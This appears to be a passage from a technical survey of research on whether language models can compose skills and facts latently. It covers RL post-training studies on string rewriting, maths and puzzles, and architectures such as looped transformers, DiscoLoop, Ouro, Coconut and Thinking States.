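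Their model learned rules for rewriting strings. If "b" can expand to "dff", for example, then "dff" can contract back to "b". The pretraining data contained sequences of single replacements in both directions. In RL, the model had to reduce a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one replacement at a time would have exceeded that limit, so the model had to merge steps. With the rules ae → c and bc → a, for instance, it can go straight from "bae" to "a". Each merged step is a small case of latent composition, because the model never writes the intermediate string, here "bc".

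With 1,024 attempts, the model without RL solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest of five levels and none of the 32 at the two hardest. After RL, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. Merged steps became common only after about 5,000 training updates, and by about 12,500 they outnumbered single replacements.

The reward checked only the format and the final symbol, so a solution could contain an invalid replacement and still be rewarded. Rejection fine-tuning produced many invalid replacements and RL produced few. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this difference to how the two methods use failures. Imitation copies everything in a successful attempt, including mistakes that did not affect the outcome. GRPO also learns from failures, so it discourages steps that appear more often in failures than in successes. The same difference might explain why imitation helped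 so little with the string functions.

RL found these shortcuts reliably only if pretraining had often shown several contractions in a row. Isolated steps alone were not enough, and neither was pretraining with a similar number of contractions but fewer of them in sequence.

A fixed replacement like "bae" to "a" could also be something the model simply memorised. The researchers therefore trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits, in which the variable names kept changing. At four levels that required merged steps, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while the same model before RL rarely solved any within 1,024. It also correctly used a simplification that training had never shown or required, reducing "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, on 7 of 9 circuits. (Y xor Y is always false, so it adds nothing.)

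### When practice on the parts is not enough

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found much less carry-over in mathematics. They used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of separate skills, then tested it on problems that needed both. Training often worked well on the skills themselves. For example, accuracy on geometry problems about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. On the combined problems, most gains were 6 points or less. The best pairing gained 15 points, and replacing either skill with a related one reduced the gain.

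These combinations are harder than nested functions. In one example, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the roots of a polynomial. In the test, it must find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is x² + 1. The model has to work out what a common divisor means for polynomials, because feeding the answer from one procedure into the other doesn't solve the problem. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that require this kind of integration. Some of the separate skills also stayed weak, with one rising only from 6% to 22%, so failure to combine those skills is unsurprising.

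Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested simple chaining and still got a negative result. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic with remainders after division by 11, using arbitrary symbols for the numbers. A composed problem might involve finding the number y that gives 5 when multiplied by 5, and then the number that gives 1 when added to y. Here y is 1 and the second number is 0.

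Before RL, one version of the model learned from worked solutions that included two-part problems, and another learned only from separate problems. Both then practised problems of three to five parts by RL. The version that had seen two-part problems improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all, although it had the individual skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this finding is in tension with the string-function results.

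In their other experiments, RL mostly taught the model to choose among methods it already had. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. When a model had already learned to work both forwards and backwards, RL raised its score on longer problems from 47.0% to 95.7% by teaching it when to use each method. The score of a model that had learned only to work forwards rose from 57.0% to 58.3%.

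Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, reach a similarly sceptical conclusion using a task in which models write programs that transform coloured grids. After fine-tuning on programs with one operation, RL produced no successes on tasks that needed two. Adding 250 two-operation examples to the fine-tuning raised pass@64, the share of tasks solved within 64 attempts, from 0 to 33.6%. RL then added about 2 percentage points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more.

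The training examples had to require composition. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally, for example, is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which the model can do in one operation. In an 8-billion-parameter model, training on examples with such shortcuts gave a pass@64 of 0.6%, compared with 18.3% for examples without them.

### Practice on whole tasks also teaches the parts

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared the two kinds of practice directly. Their tasks involve data structures, the ways programs organise information. An atomic task applies one operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. A compound task applies several operations in sequence. It might start with the same insertion, then delete the item at position 0 and insert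 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

They represent each task as a dependency graph, similar to the computation graphs in *Faith and Fate* but with operations as its points. Each of three levels of graph adds a difficulty:

| Level | Structure | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Single-skill chain | The same operation repeated, such as a series of insertions | Staying correct over many steps |
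| Multi-skill chain | Different operations in sequence, such as insertions and deletions | Switching between skills |
| Branch-merge graph | Separate branches whose results later come together | Retrieving earlier results instead of just the latest one |

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct by RL on short problems, either atomic or compound, and tested it on problems up to three times as long. Atomic training gave small gains on single-skill chains and little or none on multi-skill chains. After atomic training, the model was almost perfect at the separate operations in branch-merge graphs, but its accuracy on whole tasks fell quickly to near zero as the tasks grew. Compound training gave much higher accuracy on whole tasks and about the same accuracy on single operations, but accuracy on branch-merge graphs still dropped sharply with length.

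Two other models showed the same pattern on multi-skill chains. The pattern also appeared in a small test in which a model had to handle a single request by calling several software functions instead of one. That test is weaker evidence about chaining because the calls ran in parallel and none depended on another's result.

To explain the pattern, He and colleagues prove a limit on how often a model can fail a composed task:

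chance of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on the single operations it was trained on. C depends on how well that training covers the situations that arise during composed tasks. For a task with T operations, C is at least T, because errors can accumulate over the steps. C is larger if composed tasks often lead to situations that were rare in training.

Suppose a task has ten operations and ε, the error rate on single operations, is 1%. If every step looks like the training examples, C is 10 and the model fails at most 10% of the time. If some situation is five times as common in composed tasks as in training, C is 50 and the model could fail up to 50% of the time. In a branch-merge graph, several operations may be ready at once, and the model has to choose between them. Training on single operations never includes that choice, so even perfect accuracy on them doesn't guarantee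 any success rate on the composed task.

This is a worst case, so it explains why atomic training can fail but doesn't show that it must. Still, unfamiliar situations may account for many of the remaining errors with string functions. Yuan and colleagues taught single functions on strings of 3 to 10 letters. Some of those functions double a string or put brackets around every letter, so the next function in a chain may receive a much longer string.

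In the other direction, from composed tasks to atomic ones, errors don't accumulate. The first operation of a composed task is itself an atomic task. If a mistake there always spoils the final answer, a model that fails 10% of composed tasks can get at most 10% of first operations wrong. Compound training also gave the model more practice on the parts, because the researchers matched the number of training steps and each compound problem contains several operations.

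The asymmetry also appears without RL. In 2024, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues trained Llama-type models from scratch by ordinary next-token prediction (*Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*). One task, which involved following links between words, took about a million examples to learn, roughly ten times as many as all its sub-tasks together. Training on the sub-tasks alongside it barely helped, but learning the whole task first made a sub-task easier to learn.

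*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also finds that training on composed solutions can generalise better than training on isolated parts. It recommends supervised fine-tuning to cover every part and RL to practise new combinations.

### Which structures models learn first

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tested models separately on longer problems of a familiar kind and on problems that combine skills in a new pattern. After RL training on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers, Qwen2.5 models solved 68 to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41 to 45% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts.

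To test whether reinforcement learning (RL) could teach new patterns, the researchers removed every training puzzle built on A/B + C, including its four-number extensions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to produce these patterns, starting with the three-number version. Before RL, it could write such expressions but hardly ever used them on the right puzzles, even when given far more attempts than training allowed. RL therefore seems to have taught the model more about when a pattern is useful than about how to write it.

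Some patterns were much harder than others, even with the same number of operations. These are the shares of correct answers among four-number expressions that end in a division:

| Structure | Example | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side | (A + B) / (C − D) | 88% | 91% |
| Three on the left, one on the right | (A × B − C) / D | 77% | 83% |
| One on the left, three on the right | A / (B − C/D) | 61% | 80% |

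The balanced structure is shallower, since neither half depends on the other. The other two are equally deep, but the last requires more planning. To make 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3, a player can write 8 / (3 − 8/3). A model writing from left to right has to commit to "8 /" before it has written the denominator that makes it work. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. The effect was smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model and reversed for subtraction. Supervised fine-tuning led to a different order of learning, so the order doesn't depend on the puzzle alone.

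### Why the results differ

The clearest difference between the positive and negative results is whether RL itself included composed problems:

| Study | Composed examples taught before RL | Composed problems in RL | Effect on composed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None | None | Near zero with three or more functions |
| Yuan and colleagues | None | Pairs | About 30% with three functions |
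| Sun and colleagues | None | None | Little or no gain in most cases |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None | Three to five parts | No gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two parts | Three to five parts | Large gain |
| He and colleagues | None | None | Little or no gain on multi-skill chains |
| He and colleagues | None | Yes | Large gain |

The arithmetic experiment without two-part examples is the exception, since RL included composed problems and still failed. The problems were probably too long at the start, as five-problem chains seem to have been for Motwani and colleagues' model. The Llama model could already solve pairs of string functions given enough attempts, so RL had successes to reinforce. The arithmetic model began RL on problems with three to five parts and may never have solved one. Starting RL with two-part arithmetic problems would test this explanation.

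Mastering individual skills is necessary for combining them, but not enough. The string-trained model that lacked Countdown basics could not solve Countdown puzzles, and the model that was nearly perfect at single operations still failed on branch-merge graphs.

It also matters whether the problem states how the parts fit together. With string functions, chained arithmetic and data-structure chains, the prompt gives the operations and their order, so the model only has to carry them out. In *OMEGA* and the grid programs, the model has to discover the combination, and RL added little. The Countdown and circuit experiments show that RL can help with discovery too, but in both, the model practised composed problems directly.

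Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. RL can reinforce only what a model sometimes produces, so the model's earlier training limits where RL can start. But the range of what the model produces can grow during RL. Once pairs become reliable, chains of three succeed often enough for RL to reinforce them, and the model can eventually reach solutions it would almost never have produced before. How far this can go is still unclear, because these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and mostly short, artificial tasks.

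## Changing the architecture so that layers can be reused

Back-patching sent a partial result back through layers that had already run, which corrected the model's answers to many two-hop questions it had failed. A looped transformer builds this reuse of layers into the network. It runs the same stack of layers several times before it produces a token, and each run, or loop, starts from the hidden states that the previous one produced. For example, running four layers twice gives eight layers of computation with four layers of weights.

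Looping should help when a model can retrieve a fact only in its lower layers, too early to use it as a second hop. For "Imagine, performer, spouse", two loops would work like this:

1. In the first loop, the layers look up who performed "Imagine". The hidden state at "performer" comes to represent John Lennon.
2. The second loop starts at the first layer again, with that hidden state as part of its input.
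3. The layers combine it with "spouse" and look up Yoko Ono, using the same weights that answer the single-hop question "John Lennon, spouse".

The third step works only if the layers can treat a hidden state representing Lennon much as they treat the word "Lennon".

### Two repairs for the second hop

Zhang and colleagues, who traced the failures of their eight-layer model to the second hop, tried two repairs. The first keeps the ordinary architecture and gives layers 6 to 8 extra training. The researchers collected the hidden states that represented each entity and relation at layer 5, used them to feed the out-of-distribution facts into layer 6, and trained layers 6 to 8 to give the right answers. For "John Lennon, spouse", layer 6 would receive one hidden state for "John Lennon" and one for "spouse". The model was never trained on two-hop examples containing these facts, but its accuracy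 rose substantially on both kinds of question it had failed.

The extra training took less than an hour, after 263 hours of ordinary training. But it requires finding the layer where the bridge entity appears and presenting every missing fact to the layers above it. That is practical for a model trained on an invented world with 2,000 such facts, but much harder for one trained on the web.

The second repair is a looped architecture, in which layers 5 to 8 share their weights with layers 1 to 4. The ordinary model had scored close to zero on both of these kinds of question:

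| Looped model and data | Only the second hop out-of-distribution | Both hops out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbols | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, real facts in English | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, real facts in English | 74% | 62% |

The 84% figure is uncertain because an appendix to the same paper gives 60%. Model size may explain the difference, since looped models with more layers did better and one with four layers reached only about 10%.

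The researchers took the real facts from an unusually dense part of Wikidata, built around 100 well-connected people. They trained on 7.2 two-hop examples per in-distribution fact, far more than ordinary text is likely to provide. Training on written intermediate steps remains more accurate. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that reached nearly 100% accuracy this way on the same kind of symbolic data, with both hops out-of-distribution.

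### Depth alone is not enough

A looped model might succeed simply because it does more computation. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four-layer models in a similar invented world. The models learned to combine out-of-distribution facts with two or more loops, but never with one, which makes the model an ordinary transformer. An ordinary eight-layer model does as much computation as four layers looped twice, but it failed however long it trained, so the improvement came from sharing the weights.

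Looping also helped with longer chains. Kohli and colleagues added one hop at a time to the training questions, moving on when the model reached 95% accuracy. One model, trained with a varying number of loops, needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but very few more to reach 19. Each length had only 15,000 questions, whereas Yao and colleagues' ordinary model needed about ten times as many for each added hop. The two studies used different worlds and training schedules, but the looped model seems to have learned a procedure it could repeat.

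Running more loops at test time let the model answer questions with even longer chains. A model trained with eight loops on chains of up to 12 hops could answer 19-hop questions. But too many loops made the answers worse, an effect the researchers call overthinking.

### When the loop receives the wrong kind of input

In these tests, the entities in an out-of-distribution fact could still appear in two-hop training examples through their other facts. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ruled this out by building two worlds with the same relations but no shared entities, and training on two-hop questions from only one. A plain looped model correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about that world but 8.3% of questions about the other.

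The model had no trouble finding the bridge entity. After the first loop, the logit lens gave the correct one a probability of almost 1 in both worlds. But the hidden state was only loosely similar to the vector that the model uses for the same entity as an input word. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was about 0.3. The researchers then adjusted the hidden state between loops, without any further training:

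new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × input vector of the most likely token

Accuracy in the second world rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α at 0.1, and accuracy in both worlds approached 100% with α at about 0.5. Balesni and colleagues had suspected that a model represents a name differently as an output than as an input. This experiment is direct evidence that such a mismatch can block the second hop even when the layers store the fact.

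Fu and colleagues built the correction into their architecture, DiscoLoop. Between loops, it adds an average of all the tokens' input vectors, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. The network therefore receives something close to the word "Lennon" along with its own hidden state. DiscoLoop was almost perfect in both worlds, and reached about 95% in the second when the facts and questions were in English.

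The benefit for general language modelling was much smaller. Among models with 440 million parameters pretrained on 20 billion tokens, DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for a plain loop. Those benchmarks don't measure two-hop recall directly.

### Looped language models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two much larger looped models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. One has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and the other has 2.6 billion in 48. Both use four loops because training with eight was unstable.

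The smaller Ouro model scored 78.9% on the school maths problems in GSM8K, while Qwen3-4B, which has almost three times as many parameters, scored 72.9%. On MMLU, which relies more on knowledge, Ouro scored 67.4% and Qwen3-4B scored 73.2%. The models had different training data, but we would expect these results if looping helps a model use its knowledge without letting it store more.

Controlled experiments on small models support that explanation. Models that Zhu and colleagues trained to memorise invented biographies stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without loops. Looping greatly improved scores on nested arithmetic, in which every result was a remainder after division by 23. On the longest expressions, with 24 operations, a three-layer model scored 11.0% with one loop and 92.2% with four. An ordinary 12-layer model, which does as much computation as the four-loop model, scored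 34.8%.

Looping might still save storage indirectly. Johnston and colleagues' results suggested that an ordinary model needs two copies of a fact to use it in either hop, whereas a looped model could use one copy for both.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether models could chain stored facts, using three-hop questions of the kind Yao and colleagues had designed. They trained six-layer models with one, two or four loops on between 2.5% and 25% of all possible questions. Models with more loops needed fewer training questions to answer the rest. When trained on 120,000 questions, or 15%, models with more loops also learned faster and finished with higher accuracy. The experiment didn't test whether models could combine facts that never appeared in a multi-hop example.

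### Hidden states in place of written steps

Looping reuses layers before the model produces a token. Another approach adds steps between the question and the answer, as a chain of thought does, but passes hidden states forward instead of words. The best-known early example is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. After reading the question, the model takes its last hidden state as its next input, repeats this several times and then answers. Training starts with written reasoning steps and replaces them in stages with hidden-state steps.

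Such models are hard to train because nobody knows what the correct hidden states are, so training has to trace an error in the final answer back through every hidden step. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) report that with ten steps, this made training take about ten times as much compute.

Their own method, Thinking States, avoids this by using words inside the network:

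1. The model reads the question a few tokens at a time.
2. After each chunk, a small added block reads the hidden states near the top of the network and may write a short thought, such as "John Lennon".
3. A second block compresses the thought into vectors and adds them to the next chunk near the bottom of the network.

The thought never becomes part of the text that the main model reads. Because the training data contains the correct thoughts, the model can train on all the chunks at once.

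Amos and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B. For one two-hop test, they taught the model the necessary facts by fine-tuning. For the other, they chose questions that relied on facts it already knew.

| Method | Facts taught in fine-tuning | Facts already known | Speed compared with chain of thought, on known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 54.8% | 43.1% | 1 |
| Thinking States | 54.9% | 43.1% | 1.23 times |
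| Coconut | 33.7% | 32.6% | 1.21 times |
| iCoT, which gradually removes the written steps | 28.8% | 36.3% | 1.80 times |
| Direct answer | 33.5% | 31.9% | 2.03 times |

Thinking States matched a chain of thought and was slightly faster, while Coconut barely improved on answering directly. However, the block that Thinking States adds generates the intermediate answer as words, so the method isn't latent composition in the strict sense. The result is better evidence that written steps can be sped up than that a model can do without them. Even with a chain of thought, the model failed on most questions about facts it was supposed to know, so something besides composition was limiting its scores.

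On school maths problems, Thinking States scored 42.2%, compared with 60.5% for a chain of thought. It often calculated the wrong quantity because it started before reaching the question. In one problem, a building has 15 floors with 8 units each, and three quarters of the units are occupied. The model calculated the number of empty units in the whole building (30) instead of the number on each floor (2). Stating the question at the start as well as the end raised the overall score to 48.7%.

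### Do the hidden steps follow the problem?

A model that passes hidden states forward might use them to work through a problem in order, or it might find a shortcut. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) examined this in CODI, a method related to Coconut. CODI trains one model both to write out its steps and to replace them with a fixed number of hidden states, here six. It also trains the model to reach a similar internal state just before the answer in both cases.

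The researchers trained small models on chains of arithmetic. At each step, the model multiplies the previous result by a new number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 3, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the second gives 5 × 3 + 1 = 16.

On two-hop problems, the intermediate result was readable at all six hidden steps. Activation patching showed that it affected the answer mainly through the start of the hidden reasoning and the first two steps. Replacing the later steps had no effect, although the result was still readable there. The last input went directly to the position where the model gives its answer. On three-hop problems, both intermediate results appeared.

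With four or more hops, only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. Allowing up to 20 hidden steps did not reliably change this, even on chains of 31 hops. The model could still do well because steps in the task often discard information about earlier ones. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose information in this way.

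When the researchers divided by a prime number such as 41, no multiplier lost information and every earlier input still mattered. Accuracy then dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable. CODI therefore worked step by step on short chains but not on long ones. The study used tiny models on artificial tasks and did not cover looped transformers, which might behave differently.

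### What reuse costs

Looping reduces the number of weights a model needs, but not the computation. The 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model needs less memory for its weights than Qwen3-4B, but with four loops it does about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with over 5 billion parameters. A trained gate can end the looping early on easy tokens. At an average of 2.5 loops, the model still scored about 66% on MMLU, close to its score with all four.

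Each loop also keeps its own record of earlier tokens, which quadruples the memory needed for long texts. Zhu and colleagues found that the model needed all four records while reading the prompt but could then write its answer with just the last loop's record. Dropping the other three hardly affected its GSM8K score but lowered its score on harder maths problems from 82.4% to 80.4%.

Reinforcement learning has worked well on composed problems in ordinary models, but it did not improve Ouro after supervised fine-tuning. Fast text-generation software is designed for every token to take the same path through the network, which conflicts with stopping early. Using all four loops for every token avoided this conflict but still did not improve the model, perhaps because such small models had little left to learn after fine-tuning.

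Reasoning inside the network is also harder for people to check. Zhu and colleagues argue that Ouro's loops reflect its real reasoning, because its answers change from one loop to the next. When they asked Ouro whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs meant the same thing, its answers at the second and fourth loops agreed on only 361. But random yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time, so the earlier loop may have favoured one answer. A reader also can't tell from a changed answer what caused the change. The logit lens can recover a single bridge entity, but Liang and Pan's results suggest that it may recover much less from a long chain. Thinking States avoids most of this problem because its thoughts are in words.

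There is little evidence from large models. The clearest results on out-of-distribution facts come from small models trained on purpose-built data, and Ouro's larger version has only 2.6 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues suggest testing whether further pretraining could teach an existing large model to loop, which would avoid training one from scratch.
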